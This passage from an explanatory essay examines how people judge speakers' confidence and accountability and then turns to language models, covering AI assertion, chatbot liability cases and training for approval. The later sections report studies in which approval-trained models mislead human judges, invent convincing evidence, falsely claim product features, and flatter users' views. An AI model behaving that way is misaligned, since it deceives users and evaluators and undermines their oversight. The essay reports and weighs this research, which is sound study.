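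These participants were judging witnesses in a court case, where people expect to hear about evidence, and the experimenters told them exactly what each witness could have seen. Listeners seldom get that kind of feedback about a neighbour or a colleague.

### Confidence without words

Some people who are loudly and repeatedly wrong keep their standing. Tenney, Meikle and colleagues (2019), in *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?*, suspected that it matters whether such people put their confidence into words. In their first experiment, 444 people chose a partner for a task of guessing emotions from photographs of faces, and the partner's score would affect their chance of winning $50. Some read what two candidates had written about their own performance in a practice round. One was confident that he had done better than the vast majority, and the other thought he had probably scored below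 average. Others watched half-minute videos in which the candidates talked only about things like where they came from. One sprawled across the neighbouring chairs and spoke confidently, while the other hunched forward, looked down and spoke timidly.

At first, 68% of participants chose the confident man from his written statement and 69% chose him from his video. Participants then learned that both candidates had scored below average. Support for the confident man fell to 40% when he had boasted in writing, but 67% still chose him when he had only looked confident. Tenney and colleagues found much the same pattern when the candidates were women, and when 256 students either read the statements or met the candidates in person.

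The ratings behind these choices make it harder to call this a punishment for boasting. On a six-point scale of desirability, the confident man fell from 4.39 to 2.80 if he had boasted in writing and from 4.12 to 2.82 if he had only looked confident, so his final rating was nearly the same. His rival's ratings differed more. The man who had predicted his own low score stayed at 3.19, while the one who had only looked timid fell from 3.07 to 2.45. Explicit statements therefore mostly helped the candidate who had been modest and accurate. In the version where students met the candidates, boasting explicitly did hurt the confident man, who dropped by 0.89 points, compared with 0.41 for the man who had only acted confident.

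Tenney and colleagues attribute the difference to deniability. Nobody can quote a person's posture later, or tell from it whether the person was 60% or 95% sure. In another experiment, with 462 people, both candidates responded to their poor scores by denying they had ever been confident. Participants rated the confident man's denial and general trustworthiness at 3.63 out of 6 if they had seen him on video, and at 2.33 if they had read his boast.

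A further experiment removed the ambiguity about what the body language referred to. The 536 participants included in the analysis all watched the same clips, in which one man tapped fluently at a tablet and nodded while another hesitated. Half believed that the men were doing the practice round, and half that they were rating products online. After the bad scores came out, support for the confident man fell from 83% to 47% in the practice-round group, but only from 77% to 63% in the product-rating group. So observers will hold people accountable for their body language when they know which checkable claim it goes with, but usually they don't know.

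### Misleading by implication

A speaker can also imply a claim without stating it, which makes it easier to deny later. The film producer Samuel Bronston was asked under oath whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account himself. He replied, "The company had an account there for about six months, in Zürich." The answer was true but falsely implied that he had never had one. In 1973 the US Supreme Court held that he had not committed perjury.

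The philosopher Elizabeth Fricker argues that a speaker takes full and undeniable responsibility only for what she states outright, not for what she leaves her audience to work out. Mazzarella and colleagues used their story about the projector to test whether ordinary hearers let speakers off for what they only imply, as the court did. This time Adam says that Louis removed the projector and that it is at the central office. Joe says only that Louis gave a presentation at the central office yesterday. They then learn that Louis used a different projector. Of 41 participants, 73% preferred to ask Joe rather than Adam about kindergartens, as did 70% of 50 people in a repeat of the study. Neither study found a clear difference in which man participants chose for the demeaning project.

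Taking a claim for granted instead of stating it gave speakers no such protection. Someone who says "It was Louis who removed the projector" takes for granted that somebody removed it. Participants treated speakers who did this just like speakers who made the claim outright, and the 151 people split almost exactly in half between the two.

Joe's advantage may have less to do with implication in general than with this particular hint. What he said was true, and about six in ten of those who read his answer did not agree that he had meant the projector was gone, which makes the hint easy to forgive. The main analysis left these participants out, but the preference for Joe held when Mazzarella and colleagues put them back in.

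Bonalumi, Scott-Phillips and colleagues (2020), in *Commitment and communication*, reached the opposite conclusion with promises. In one story, Andrea asks Jen to check her thesis within three days. Jen either says "I have some free time tomorrow" or adds that she will read it then, and she returns it a day after the deadline. In another version, Jen makes the explicit promise, but the deadline is still two weeks off. The 294 participants read this story or a similar one. They were about as reluctant to rely on the speaker again whether she had promised outright or only implied it, and much more forgiving when nothing had depended on the promise. The explicit wording made them only somewhat more inclined to say that a *promise* had been broken.

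Bonalumi and colleagues conclude that speakers are committed to what they mean, and that courts and marriage ceremonies are unusual in how much exact words matter. Their evidence comes from promises, and they failed to find a difference, which is weaker than showing that none exists. But the two sets of results are easier to reconcile than the conclusions drawn from them. Jen was answering a request, and her words made sense as an answer only if she meant to help, whereas Joe could have been passing on a fact that might be useful.

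On this reading, a hint protects the speaker to the extent that it has an innocent interpretation. Mazzarella and colleagues give an example, adapted from the philosopher Paul Grice, of a hint that has none. Mary is afraid that her husband is having an affair and asks her friend Susy about it. Susy says she saw him at the cinema with a woman, knowing that the woman was his sister. Susy can insist that she never said anything about an affair, but Mary is unlikely to accept that excuse.

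Bronston is closer to Susy than to Joe. The lawyer had asked about Bronston's personal accounts, and an answer about the company's was relevant only if it meant "no". In private life, Bronston would probably have lost the trust of anyone who found out, whatever the court decided. A misleading speaker who, like Joe, has an innocent interpretation to fall back on is a harder case for the theory. In the earlier cost model, she can be found out and still keep many of the future dealings that an outright liar would lose.

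### Before the truth comes out

Anne Reboul, who has written on the evolution of implicit communication, argues that hearers are less likely to examine a hint critically than a plain statement, because the speaker hasn't committed herself to a hint. If hearers took a speaker's exposure into account in advance, they would be warier of hints. The projector experiment might have offered some evidence on this, because each participant typed a message to Louis after reading the two replies and before learning the truth. The messages could have revealed whose account participants had accepted, but Mazzarella and colleagues included them only to draw people into the story and did not analyse them.

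In all these studies, hearers penalize speakers only after learning the truth. Before that, they prefer confident speakers, for at least two possible reasons. They may sense that a confident speaker has more to lose, or they may have noticed, without thinking about penalties, that people who sound sure usually know what they are talking about. Research that Pozzi and Mazzarella cite points to the second reason. People believe a confident speaker when the matter is knowable and a cautious speaker when it isn't, which suggests that they are judging what the speaker could know.

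The first choices in Tenney's experiments also count against the idea that hearers consider what a speaker stands to lose. A written boast puts a candidate at greater risk than a confident posture does, yet the two were equally persuasive. Body language raised the confident man's ratings somewhat more when people thought he was doing the task itself. But confidence about the task is also better evidence of skill at it, so this doesn't show that they were thinking about his risk.

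People can even respond to a signal without believing that it is informative. Bradley (2024), in *Real-effort and Communication*, tested promises that took their senders different amounts of effort. Recipients trusted the more laborious promises more often, although their senders were not significantly more trustworthy. When asked, recipients didn't rate those promises as more reliable either. The promises differed in effort and not in any penalty, so the result bears on commitment only indirectly. Still, it is a reason not to infer what hearers think from whom they trust.

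A direct test would keep the words the same and change what the speaker stands to lose. For example, a colleague you will see tomorrow and a stranger about to leave town for good might both have just come from the bridge, and each might tell you, "I'm sure it's closed." If hearers consider what a speaker stands to lose, they should give the stranger's word less weight. None of these experiments made that comparison. If hearers turned out to trust both speakers equally, the second premise would hold only in a weaker form. Penalties would discourage speakers from sounding surer than they are, hearers would learn that confident people are usually right, and they would keep believing confident people even after the penalties were gone.

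## What a language model and its maker have at stake

The third premise of the argument about machines is partly that a language model does not face the consequences that help keep human speakers honest. The rest of the premise, that a model's fluency and confidence mean less than a person's, depends largely on how developers train the model. Few people think a chatbot fears being found out. But accountability has several parts, and some human speakers lack a few of them too. Even if a model has nothing to lose, the company behind it may have a great deal to lose.

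### The parts of accountability

A speaker is accountable if others can identify her and penalize her when what she said proves false. Besides the conditions already described (a lasting identity, a record that hearers can consult, claims that somebody can check, and a penalty for false ones), one more has to hold before this can keep her honest. The penalty, or the prospect of it, must affect what she says next. Different sources meet these five conditions to very different degrees:

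| Source | Lasting identity | Record | Checkable claims | Penalty | Effect on later statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour | yes | yes | mostly | you trust her less, and so may the street | yes |
| Anonymous pamphlet | no | no | sometimes | none | none |
| Salesman about to emigrate | until he leaves | yes, a good one | after he has left | none that he will feel | none |
| Encyclopedia | yes | yes | yes | the publisher loses sales | corrections in the next edition |
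| Ghost-written speech | yes, the politician's | yes | often | falls on the politician | yes, if he reads the drafts |
| Chatbot | the name lasts, but the model behind it changes | scattered across private chats | sometimes | falls on the company, if on anyone | when the company retrains or replaces the model |

The pamphlet lacks nearly everything, but its readers can see that. The salesman is more dangerous because his customers don't know he is leaving on Friday. He has traded in the town for twenty years and they speak well of him. In the earlier calculation about repeated dealings, his departure cuts the weight he gives to the future almost to zero, so even certain discovery won't deter him. His good record is genuine, but he earned it when he expected to see his customers again.

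People are right to trust a good encyclopedia, even though it can't be embarrassed, because its publisher loses sales over errors and so pays editors to catch them. Similarly, a politician suffers for the words a speechwriter chose, but he can read the draft and strike out a sentence that would get him into trouble. The maker of a chatbot also answers for words it didn't choose, but it reads almost none of the millions of replies the chatbot gives each day.

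Hearers can hardly miss that the pamphlet's author has no stake. They would notice the same about the salesman only if they knew his plans, and the experiments on confidence don't settle whether they would then trust him any less.

Failing to notice that a speaker has nothing to lose does little harm if such speakers are rare. Suppose 2 of every 100 claims you hear come from people with nothing to lose, and half of those claims are false. If you believe them all, you pick up one falsehood from these people per hundred claims you hear. If 50 of every 100 claims came from such people, you would pick up 25. These figures don't describe language models, which are right far more than half the time on most questions. But a habit of ignoring stakes that does people little harm among their neighbours may do more once much of their information comes from speakers with nothing to lose.

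### Warmth and disinterest

Listeners also consider what a speaker seems to want. Maynard applies his idea of the honest non-signal, a real feature that doesn't indicate what it would in a person, to warmth and lack of motive as well as fluency. A friend who listens to your troubles at midnight makes herself easier to hurt. A chatbot's warmth is real in the sense that developers have tuned the chatbot to be helpful and agreeable, but Maynard calls it warmth without stakes because nobody can hurt, exploit or disappoint the chatbot.

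The chatbot also earns no commission and isn't running for office. When a person has nothing to gain from misleading you, that is a good reason to trust her. Maynard's point is that a language model has no interests at all, which is a different thing. The earlier calculation shows why the difference matters. A speaker there misleads people if the gain is larger than the expected loss, and for a speaker without interests both are zero. Nothing tempts it to lie, but nothing rewards it for checking its facts either. The danger that remains is the one Mercier described with the apple tree, where the informant passes on a story without taking care over it. (Training muddies this, because a model that developers have rewarded for pleasing answers may act much like a speaker who gains by pleasing.)

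Maynard connects the missing motive to the persuasion knowledge model, a theory from consumer research. Friestad and Wright, who developed it, proposed that people become more critical when they recognize an attempt to persuade them. Users may not recognize one in a chat presented as help. Maynard concedes that the organizations deploying the systems may have interests of their own. A user who remembers that a company wants her subscription therefore has some reason for caution.

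Maynard suspects that conversation triggers the judgments people make about other people, even in users who know they are typing to software. This differs from automation bias, in which people such as pilots and doctors treat an automated aid as a machine but rely on it too much, and don't check it even when checking is easy. Users can also hand over the judging itself, by asking the chatbot whether an argument is good or whether they should trust a source.

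Maynard speculates that sophisticated users may be more exposed than others because they use the systems more, are confident that they would spot a problem, and are good at finding reasons for whatever they have come to believe. A programmer may catch every function name the chatbot invents and still not notice that it has changed how she frames the problem. Maynard admits that experience might equally sharpen sophisticated users' judgment.

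He also thinks that a chatbot that never made a mistake could still do harm, because people who stopped evaluating its answers might also stop evaluating less reliable sources. This is harder to accept because checking a source that is never wrong is wasted effort, so all of the harm would have to come from people not checking the other sources.

### An imagined speaker

In *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science*, Kubsch (2026) starts from the same theory of vigilance but reaches a starker conclusion. Hearers can judge a human speaker by her motives, her record and the reputation she is staking, and can ask whom she heard the claim from. A language model's answer draws on more sources than the model could list, and no speaker stakes a reputation on it. Kubsch writes that in a plain chat "nothing real remains" for hearers to assess in these ways. Citations let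 them trace part of where a claim came from, but a fabricated reference looks exactly like a genuine one, so they have to check each citation too.

Readers still judge the source, however. Research on how people read conflicting documents suggests that they turn to the source precisely when they can't judge the content themselves. Kubsch argues that chatbot users invent a source, imagining a speaker based on the text's tone and confidence and their own beliefs about experts. A reader who thinks of science as settled and technical imagines an authority she has no standing to question, while a reader whose community has suffered at the hands of scientists may imagine, from the same words, someone who deserves suspicion. Kubsch considers both the same failure, because each reader judges the imagined speaker and never gets to the content.

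This is also Kubsch's answer to Mercier, who argued in 2020 that people are hard to fool. Kubsch agrees about human communication, where a confident speaker risks her reputation and faces consequences over time for being wrong. He claims that people's ability to judge sources is intact, but that the cues it depends on no longer indicate what they used to. As a test, he predicts that when a claim is beyond them, readers with well-adjusted vigilance will take it to somebody who can check it or leave the question open, while other readers will let the imagined speaker settle it. There is no data on this prediction yet.

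"Nothing real" is too strong. A chatbot has a name, a maker and a version, and somebody who asks one for spreadsheet formulas every day soon learns how often they work. Kubsch is more convincing when he says only that nobody stakes a reputation on *this claim in particular*. Your neighbour can stake more of her reputation on one sentence than on another, but the maker's reputation depends on how the chatbot does overall, so it won't help you decide which of today's answers to rely on.

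### Whether a machine can assert anything

If asserting something means taking responsibility for its truth, as Peirce thought, a chatbot may not be asserting anything. In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) set two requirements for asserters. An asserter's outputs must have the function of describing how things are, and those who deal with it must be able to sanction it. A model that merely continues text fails the first requirement. They think models tuned for correctness may meet it but still fail the second.

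Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, explain why current chatbots probably cannot be sanctioned. On Butlin and Viebahn's account, you can sanction a speaker only if hearers track her credibility, she is sensitive to this tracking, and losing credibility is bad for her. Users can track a chatbot's credibility, and training on human ratings arguably makes some chatbots sensitive to it. But losing credibility is not bad for the chatbot. Butlin and Viebahn compare it to a thermometer with a button that people press when a reading is wrong. After enough presses, the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself, which improves its readings but does not punish it. For a loss to be bad for a system, they suggest, the system would probably have to be conscious or care about something, and they see little reason to think current chatbots meet either condition.

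Correcting a thermometer after a wrong reading improves its next one, but a thermometer can't be deterred. Deterrence works before a mistake, because a speaker who foresees a penalty checks her facts. Like thermometers, chatbots clearly do receive correction.

Williams and Bayne argue against flatly denying that chatbots make assertions. Chatbots state, ask, joke and warn, and they can defend, explain or withdraw a claim. Williams and Bayne also cite experiments on two language models in which researchers found internal activity that tracked whether a statement was true, and could make the models treat false statements as true by changing that activity. Because children learn to assert gradually, Williams and Bayne propose a category of "proto-assertion" for speakers, including toddlers and chatbots, who have only some of the required abilities or have them only partly. They note that toddlers,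 like chatbots, aren't really harmed by losing credibility.

That last comparison doesn't reassure a hearer much. Adults can enjoy a toddler's reports about dinosaurs without relying on her, and they don't ask her whether two medicines are safe to take together. When the question is whether to rely on an answer, a speaker with nothing to lose lacks the condition that matters, even if it meets all the others.

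Perhaps a person or company speaks through the machine. The philosopher Philip Nickel describes a father who sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour. She does the talking, but he is responsible for what she says. Nickel held that people or companies are responsible for artificial speech in the same way, or else nobody is. Green and Michel give the clearer case of a police department that uses an AI system to issue traffic fines and implicitly endorses whatever the system issues. Williams and Bayne reply that a general-purpose chatbot has no obvious equivalent of the father or the police department, because nobody wrote or approved the particular sentence.

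Butlin and Viebahn see a further difficulty. Someone who reads out another person's script only relays an assertion, but a spokesman who chooses his own words makes an assertion himself, about what his employer believes, and people can blame him if he gets it wrong. A chatbot has the spokesman's freedom with words, but nobody can hold it responsible in the same way.

Other accounts also assign the machine no responsibility. Mallory (2023), *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, treats talking with a chatbot as a kind of make-believe in which the chatbot is a prop, much as a cardboard box can be a fire engine. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) describes a language model as inheriting the products of people's testimony but lacking a testifier's standing, because no speaker in the exchange takes responsibility.

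People can learn from words that nobody vouches for. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) asks why an announcement over an airport loudspeaker should be an assertion when an employee makes it but not when a computer does. Either way, the passengers learn which gate to go to. Even *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* grants that people can gain true beliefs and even knowledge from those outputs.

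In the master's thesis *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models*, DuVall (2026) concludes that a language model can be a credible expert under the right conditions, but can't be a credible ordinary testifier, whose word alone justifies belief. According to reductionism, one theory of testimony, you need positive reasons to think a speaker reliable before their word justifies belief. If a friend you know to be truthful and a new neighbour you have never met each tell you that the main road is closed, only the friend's word justifies believing it. In another master's thesis, *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, Bell (2026) thinks that philosophers should stop stretching words like "testimony" to fit machines, and should instead treat a machine as if it were a human testifier where the likeness helps to answer a particular question. The likeness is poor for questions about what a speaker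 has to lose.

The first half of the third premise holds up well for the machine itself. Whether this leaves hearers worse off depends on what else backs the machine's words. Passengers, for example, trust an airport loudspeaker because the airport runs it.

### The company's name

A company that sells a chatbot has far more at risk than a neighbour does. It may have millions of customers, it expects to be in business for years, and reporters will spread word of its failures, so it has a great deal of future business to lose if people stop trusting it. The company also decides how to train the model, so any penalty falls on someone who can change what the model says.

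Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, expected penalties for machine falsehoods to fall on the people and organizations that deploy the systems, but gave reasons to think that they would be weaker than the penalties for a person's own lies:

- Many laws against falsehood require an intention to deceive, which is hard to locate when no person chose the words.
- Outsiders may not know who deployed the system.
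- If they do know, the deployer can say that the falsehood was an accident, and this may be true.
- Somebody who wants to spread lies widely normally has to recruit helpers, any of whom might expose him, whereas a machine removes the need for them.

The penalty a company faces also depends on how displeased its customers are, which is only loosely related to whether the chatbot misled them. Users leave when it tells them truths they dislike, and they stay when they like its answers and never discover the errors. Shieber's doubts about reputation apply here, because a penalty deters misleading speech less if honest speakers also suffer it.

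In 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, ruled out claims after the trip, and Air Canada refused to pay. Before a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, the airline argued that it wasn't liable for the chatbot's information. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the argument. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) it found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and ordered it to pay about 812 Canadian dollars.

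Nearly every part of accountability was present. The chatbot spoke on the airline's own website about the airline's own rules, so there was no doubt about who stood behind it, as with the police department and its fines. Moffatt had a screenshot, and he had lost a definite sum. (Air Canada did not explain how the chatbot worked, so it may not have been a language model.)

In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), by contrast, a Georgia court ruled for the maker of a general-purpose chatbot. A journalist had asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit, and it answered that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling money from a gun-rights organization. The lawsuit had nothing to do with Walters, and he sued OpenAI for defamation. ChatGPT came with warnings that it could produce false information, and the journalist hadn't believed the answer, which he soon found to be untrue. The judge held that a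 reasonable reader in his position would not have taken the answer as fact. She also found that Walters had not shown negligence or any damage to himself.

In the experiment with the two witnesses, people believed the hedging witness less. A company can avoid that loss of trust, because its chatbot's answer can persuade users by sounding certain while a warning elsewhere on the screen, that the chatbot makes mistakes, helps the company in court. The company would gain no unfair advantage if the warning made users trust each answer less. The journalist in the Walters case did discount the chatbot's answer, but he could read the lawsuit for himself.

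EU law will soon make a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand liable for harm to people, even if the company was not at fault. Consumers in the EU have been able to claim compensation for damage from defective products since 1985, and the European Commission's *Liability for defective products* notes that the EU updated the rules in 2024. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the new directive into national law. The directive does not cover money that an agent loses, and ActuIA reports that JPMorgan leaves the losses of its AI agent with the customer. The directive would not cover Moffatt's air fare either.

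It is unclear whether the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive applies when a chatbot's bad advice injures somebody. The directive covers software, but its preamble excludes information itself from the definition of a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not a defective product when its health column told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A chatbot is software that produces information, so courts will have to decide whether the software or the information caused the injury.

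The European Commission also proposed, and later withdrew, an AI Liability Directive that would have made it easier to sue over harm caused by somebody's fault. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discussed the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, including how hard it is to assign responsibility when several companies contribute to one system. Later that month, in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, Stanciuc (2026) reported that lawmakers were split over bringing liability rules back. A Green member compared harmful AI to a phone charger that explodes in your house, which nobody would call innovative.

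### Private errors and public records

Most machine errors will never reach a court, so companies must be held accountable mainly through their reputations, and that requires people to hear about the errors. If a chatbot gives a million people the same wrong answer about a drug and one in a thousand finds out, a thousand people have the same complaint. They can find one another online, and a reporter can write about it. If the chatbot instead gives each of the million a different wrong answer, there may still be a thousand complaints, but each concerns a different private conversation, and nobody who complains can tell whether the error is part of a pattern or just bad luck. Gossip about a neighbour works better because the people comparing notes know one another and the neighbour.

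The users who do find out can't do much about it either. A neighbour will probably remember being corrected. Correcting a chatbot may change the rest of that conversation, but it changes the answers other people get only if the company collects the complaint and trains on it.

Machines are in some respects easier to check than people. Testing one doctor tells an examiner about that doctor, whereas testing one copy of a model tells the examiner about every copy, because they all share the same parameters. Evans and colleagues point out that there is no comparable way to certify that a human being is robustly truthful. A company could also record everything its model tells people, in case somebody challenges it later, whereas recording everything people say would require surveillance that few would accept.

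Evans and colleagues proposed a standard for such testing: avoiding "negligent falsehoods". These are statements that AI systems of the time should have been able to recognize as unacceptably likely to be false. They can be judged without evidence of intent to deceive and without tracing who was harmed, so the standard suits a speaker whose main fault is carelessness. A certifier would test systems before release, and an adjudicator would rule on particular statements afterwards. Whoever controls either body could use it for censorship.

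Kubsch cites two measurements of reliability. A check of research proposals that a leading model had drafted without access to the literature found that 44.5% of the references were fabricated. In an audit, physicians judged 5–13% of public chatbots' answers to patients' medical questions to be unsafe. If errors are independent, somebody who asks ten such questions has a 40–75% chance of getting at least one unsafe answer. The first figure is weak evidence about a chatbot that can search for papers, and the second would be easier to interpret alongside the rate for human doctors answering the same questions.

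A published error rate can help people decide how readily to believe a chatbot, but it doesn't help them tell its true answers from its false ones, because the rate is the same for both. A neighbour who is sure that one shop is open and unsure about another shows her listeners which claim to trust more. Error rates for separate topics would give people some of that information, as would a chatbot whose stated confidence had proved accurate in tests.

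Marchal and colleagues recommend that developers go further and build systems whose individual claims people can audit. On request, a system should set out its evidence, the tools it used, how it weighed conflicting findings, and the conditions under which its conclusion would no longer hold, much as the methods section of a scientific paper does. This could work whether or not the system has beliefs or cares about its reputation, but only if its account is faithful. Marchal and colleagues warn that the reasoning current models display can be plausible without reflecting how they reached their answers.

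A track record also has to belong to the system that is answering. Companies regularly replace the model behind a familiar name, and a user who learned over several months what the old model got right may trust the new one just as much. For this reason, Evans and colleagues say a certifier would also need a guarantee that the system people are using is the one that passed the test.

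## How training for approval changes the signs people rely on

A source with nothing at stake can still give useful signs. A fuel gauge has no reputation to protect, but drivers can rely on it because its needle moves with the fuel level. The third premise also claims that a language model's fluency and confidence carry less information than a person's. Even if the model has nothing to lose, that claim doesn't follow, because it depends on whether fluency and confidence vary with the truth of what the model produces.

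### Approval now, discovery later

Suppose a shopper asks a chatbot whether a television has an 8K screen. The chatbot could answer "Yes, it's a beautiful 8K set" or "The listing doesn't say". In approval training, a judge reads both answers and picks the better one. The judge isn't going to buy the television and, unless they can look up the specifications, may well find the first answer more helpful. If so, training makes answers like it more common. If the television turns out not to be 8K, a customer finds out weeks later, too late to affect the training.

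Reputation penalizes a speaker after the hearer has believed a false claim and discovered the error. Approval training counts an error against an answer only if the judge notices it while reading, so it has no equivalent of p, the chance of eventual discovery that deterred lies in the earlier model of repeated dealings. The two systems therefore reward the same answers when judges can check them on the spot, but not otherwise.

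Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained small language models as shop assistants that could see a table of product features hidden from the customer. A larger language model played the customer and judged the service, either straight after the conversation or after learning how the simulated purchase had turned out. As training on immediate verdicts went on, the customers' satisfaction rose while the real value of their purchases fell. In one example, the model trained on immediate verdicts claimed that two televisions had 8K screens when neither did, while the model trained on later verdicts reported that none of the televisions had an 8K screen.

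Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with one assistant or the other:

| | Trained on immediate verdicts | Trained on verdicts after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |
| Real value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |

When they bought, customers were about equally satisfied with both assistants. Liang and colleagues found that satisfaction with the second assistant was related to how good the customer's decision was, but they found no significant relation for the first. The experiment shows the mechanism in isolation, since no customer could check anything before deciding. It doesn't show how often commercial chatbots mislead people.

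### What a fluent answer is worth

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a cue should change a belief. Take the odds you gave the claim beforehand, and multiply them by how often the cue accompanies right answers divided by how often it accompanies wrong ones:

odds after = odds before × P(cue | right) / P(cue | wrong)

Here is an example with invented figures, in which informed people are always right and uninformed people always wrong. In it, 80% of informed people and 20% of uninformed people give fluent, specific, confident answers. Of 100 informed and 100 uninformed speakers, 100 will sound fluent, and 80 of those will be informed. So if you think a speaker is as likely to be informed as not, a fluent answer should raise your belief that they are informed from 50% to 80%.

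Now suppose a language model sounds like this in 95% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones. The odds go up by a factor of only 95/90, about 1.06, so your belief should move from 50% to 51%. Someone who responds to the model as she would to a person ends up at 80% on almost no evidence.

We can also express these figures as discrimination (d′) and threshold (c). A hearer who believes every fluent answer accepts 80% of people's true claims and 20% of their false ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.7 and a c of 0. She accepts 95% of the machine's true claims and 90% of its false ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.4 and a c of about −1.5. She follows the same rule in both cases, but with the machine she tells true from false much less well and accepts far more claims.

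This may do her little harm if the machine is usually right. Suppose it is right 95% of the time. Out of 1,000 answers, about 900 will be right and fluent and 45 wrong and fluent, so fewer than 5% of the answers she accepts are false, compared with 20% for the human speakers in the example, half of whom are uninformed. She ends up better informed even though she misreads the machine's fluency. If anything, she is too sceptical if she still takes a fluent answer to be 80% likely to be true.

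Errors aren't spread evenly, though. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 questions are ordinary and the machine gets 99% of them right, while the other 100 are obscure and it gets 59% of them right. It is still right 95% of the time overall, but 41 of its 50 errors are about obscure matters, and they sound the same as its other answers. A knowledgeable person would probably slow down or hedge on the obscure questions. Users who know which questions are hard can partly make up for this themselves.

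### What judges reward

Whether real models resemble the invented one depends partly on what judges like. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that judges often choose a confident, slightly wrong answer over a hedged, accurate one. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo had already tested a similar claim in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023). They instructed several language models to answer either cautiously or authoritatively, and hid these instructions from the people judging the answers. One group rated each answer's overall quality, another marked its errors, and a third rated its assertiveness. The researchers also did their own, more careful check of a sample of 300 answers for each type of error.

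The hired judges missed factual errors, especially in assertive answers. They reported more factual errors in the cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer there. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong. Ratings of assertiveness and quality had a correlation of 0.68, but Hosking and colleagues couldn't tell whether assertive answers seemed better or good answers seemed more assertive. Answers in more complex language contained fewer factual errors, but the judges overlooked this cue.

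These preferences can pass into the reward models that stand in for human judges. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the leader on a standard benchmark. They added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of some answers and left others unhedged. All five models significantly favoured unhedged wrong answers over hedged wrong ones, and their accuracy at identifying right answers fell by an average of 22.6% when the right answer was hedged. Kubsch notes that sophisticated readers can take an apt hedge as a sign of a careful source, but training with reward models like these would lead a language model to leave it out.

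Part of this can be fixed. Fein and colleagues found the pattern of activity inside each reward model that corresponded to hedging and subtracted it. Afterwards the models favoured direct answers on questions they had judged correctly and hedged answers on questions they had got wrong. This suggests they had some information about their own uncertainty, which their preference for bluntness had masked.

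Fixing one bias can create another. Some newer reward models, whose developers had tried to remove a preference for long answers, favoured short wrong answers over long right ones. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that a penalty on length also removes hedges, because they add words. It reports that under such a penalty, accuracy fell and the model's confidence became a worse guide to whether its answers were right, though it tested only one reward model on one dataset and didn't directly measure whether reliance on confident wording had increased. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that reward models and AI judges had an 89.5% preference for structured answers, and readers can also easily mistake structure for care.

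### The experiment on misled judges

The best-known evidence that approval training makes errors harder to catch comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the technical name for approval training. The researchers hired 35 experienced readers to judge answers to questions about long passages, with three minutes for each answer, and 10 computing students to judge programs, with ten minutes for each program. The readers could see the passage and the students could run the code. None of them knew whether an answer came from the model before or after approval training.

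Training made the models hardly any more correct, but the judges accepted wrong answers much more often:

| Task | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, with a reward model built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, with a general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

With the reward model built for the task, judges' overall error rate on the questions rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than guessing. The trained models still invented evidence, but more convincingly, and they no longer switched from defending one answer to defending the other. Their faulty programs were harder to read and more often passed the students' few simple tests. The students spent slightly longer on the programs produced after training, so they weren't being lazy.

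Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to build on this work, but their paper, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, questions whether the set-up caused the result. The code cut the passages so short during training that, by their estimate, 86–88% of the questions were impossible to answer. The reward model never saw the passage, so it could reward only how an argument sounded. The trained model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time. When they gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer language model and made the set-up more realistic in other ways, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training.

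Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the study with human judges. They also report that Wen and colleagues regard the limited information as an intended part of the design, since real judges often lack the full facts. Even so, the figures in the table may show what happens when nothing in training distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, and they shouldn't be read as the effect of ordinary approval training. Even that narrower reading is uncertain, because when Chandna and colleagues again took most of the passage away from the newer model, it learned little but didn't become more misleading.

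In the rerun, a reward model trained on people's preferences improved accuracy by 23 points once it had the passage, so approval can be a good guide to truth when the people giving it can see the evidence. Chandna and colleagues accept the general risk of training for approval, and add that it has already appeared in commercial systems trained on feedback from users rather than hired judges.

### Agreement

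Users often already have an opinion when they ask a question, and a model may agree with them or flatter them at the expense of accuracy or good judgment. Researchers call this sycophancy. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* how approval training can increase it. In an idealized form of the training, each possible answer's probability is multiplied by e^(βr), where r is the answer's score and β is the strength of the training, and the results are rescaled to add up to one.

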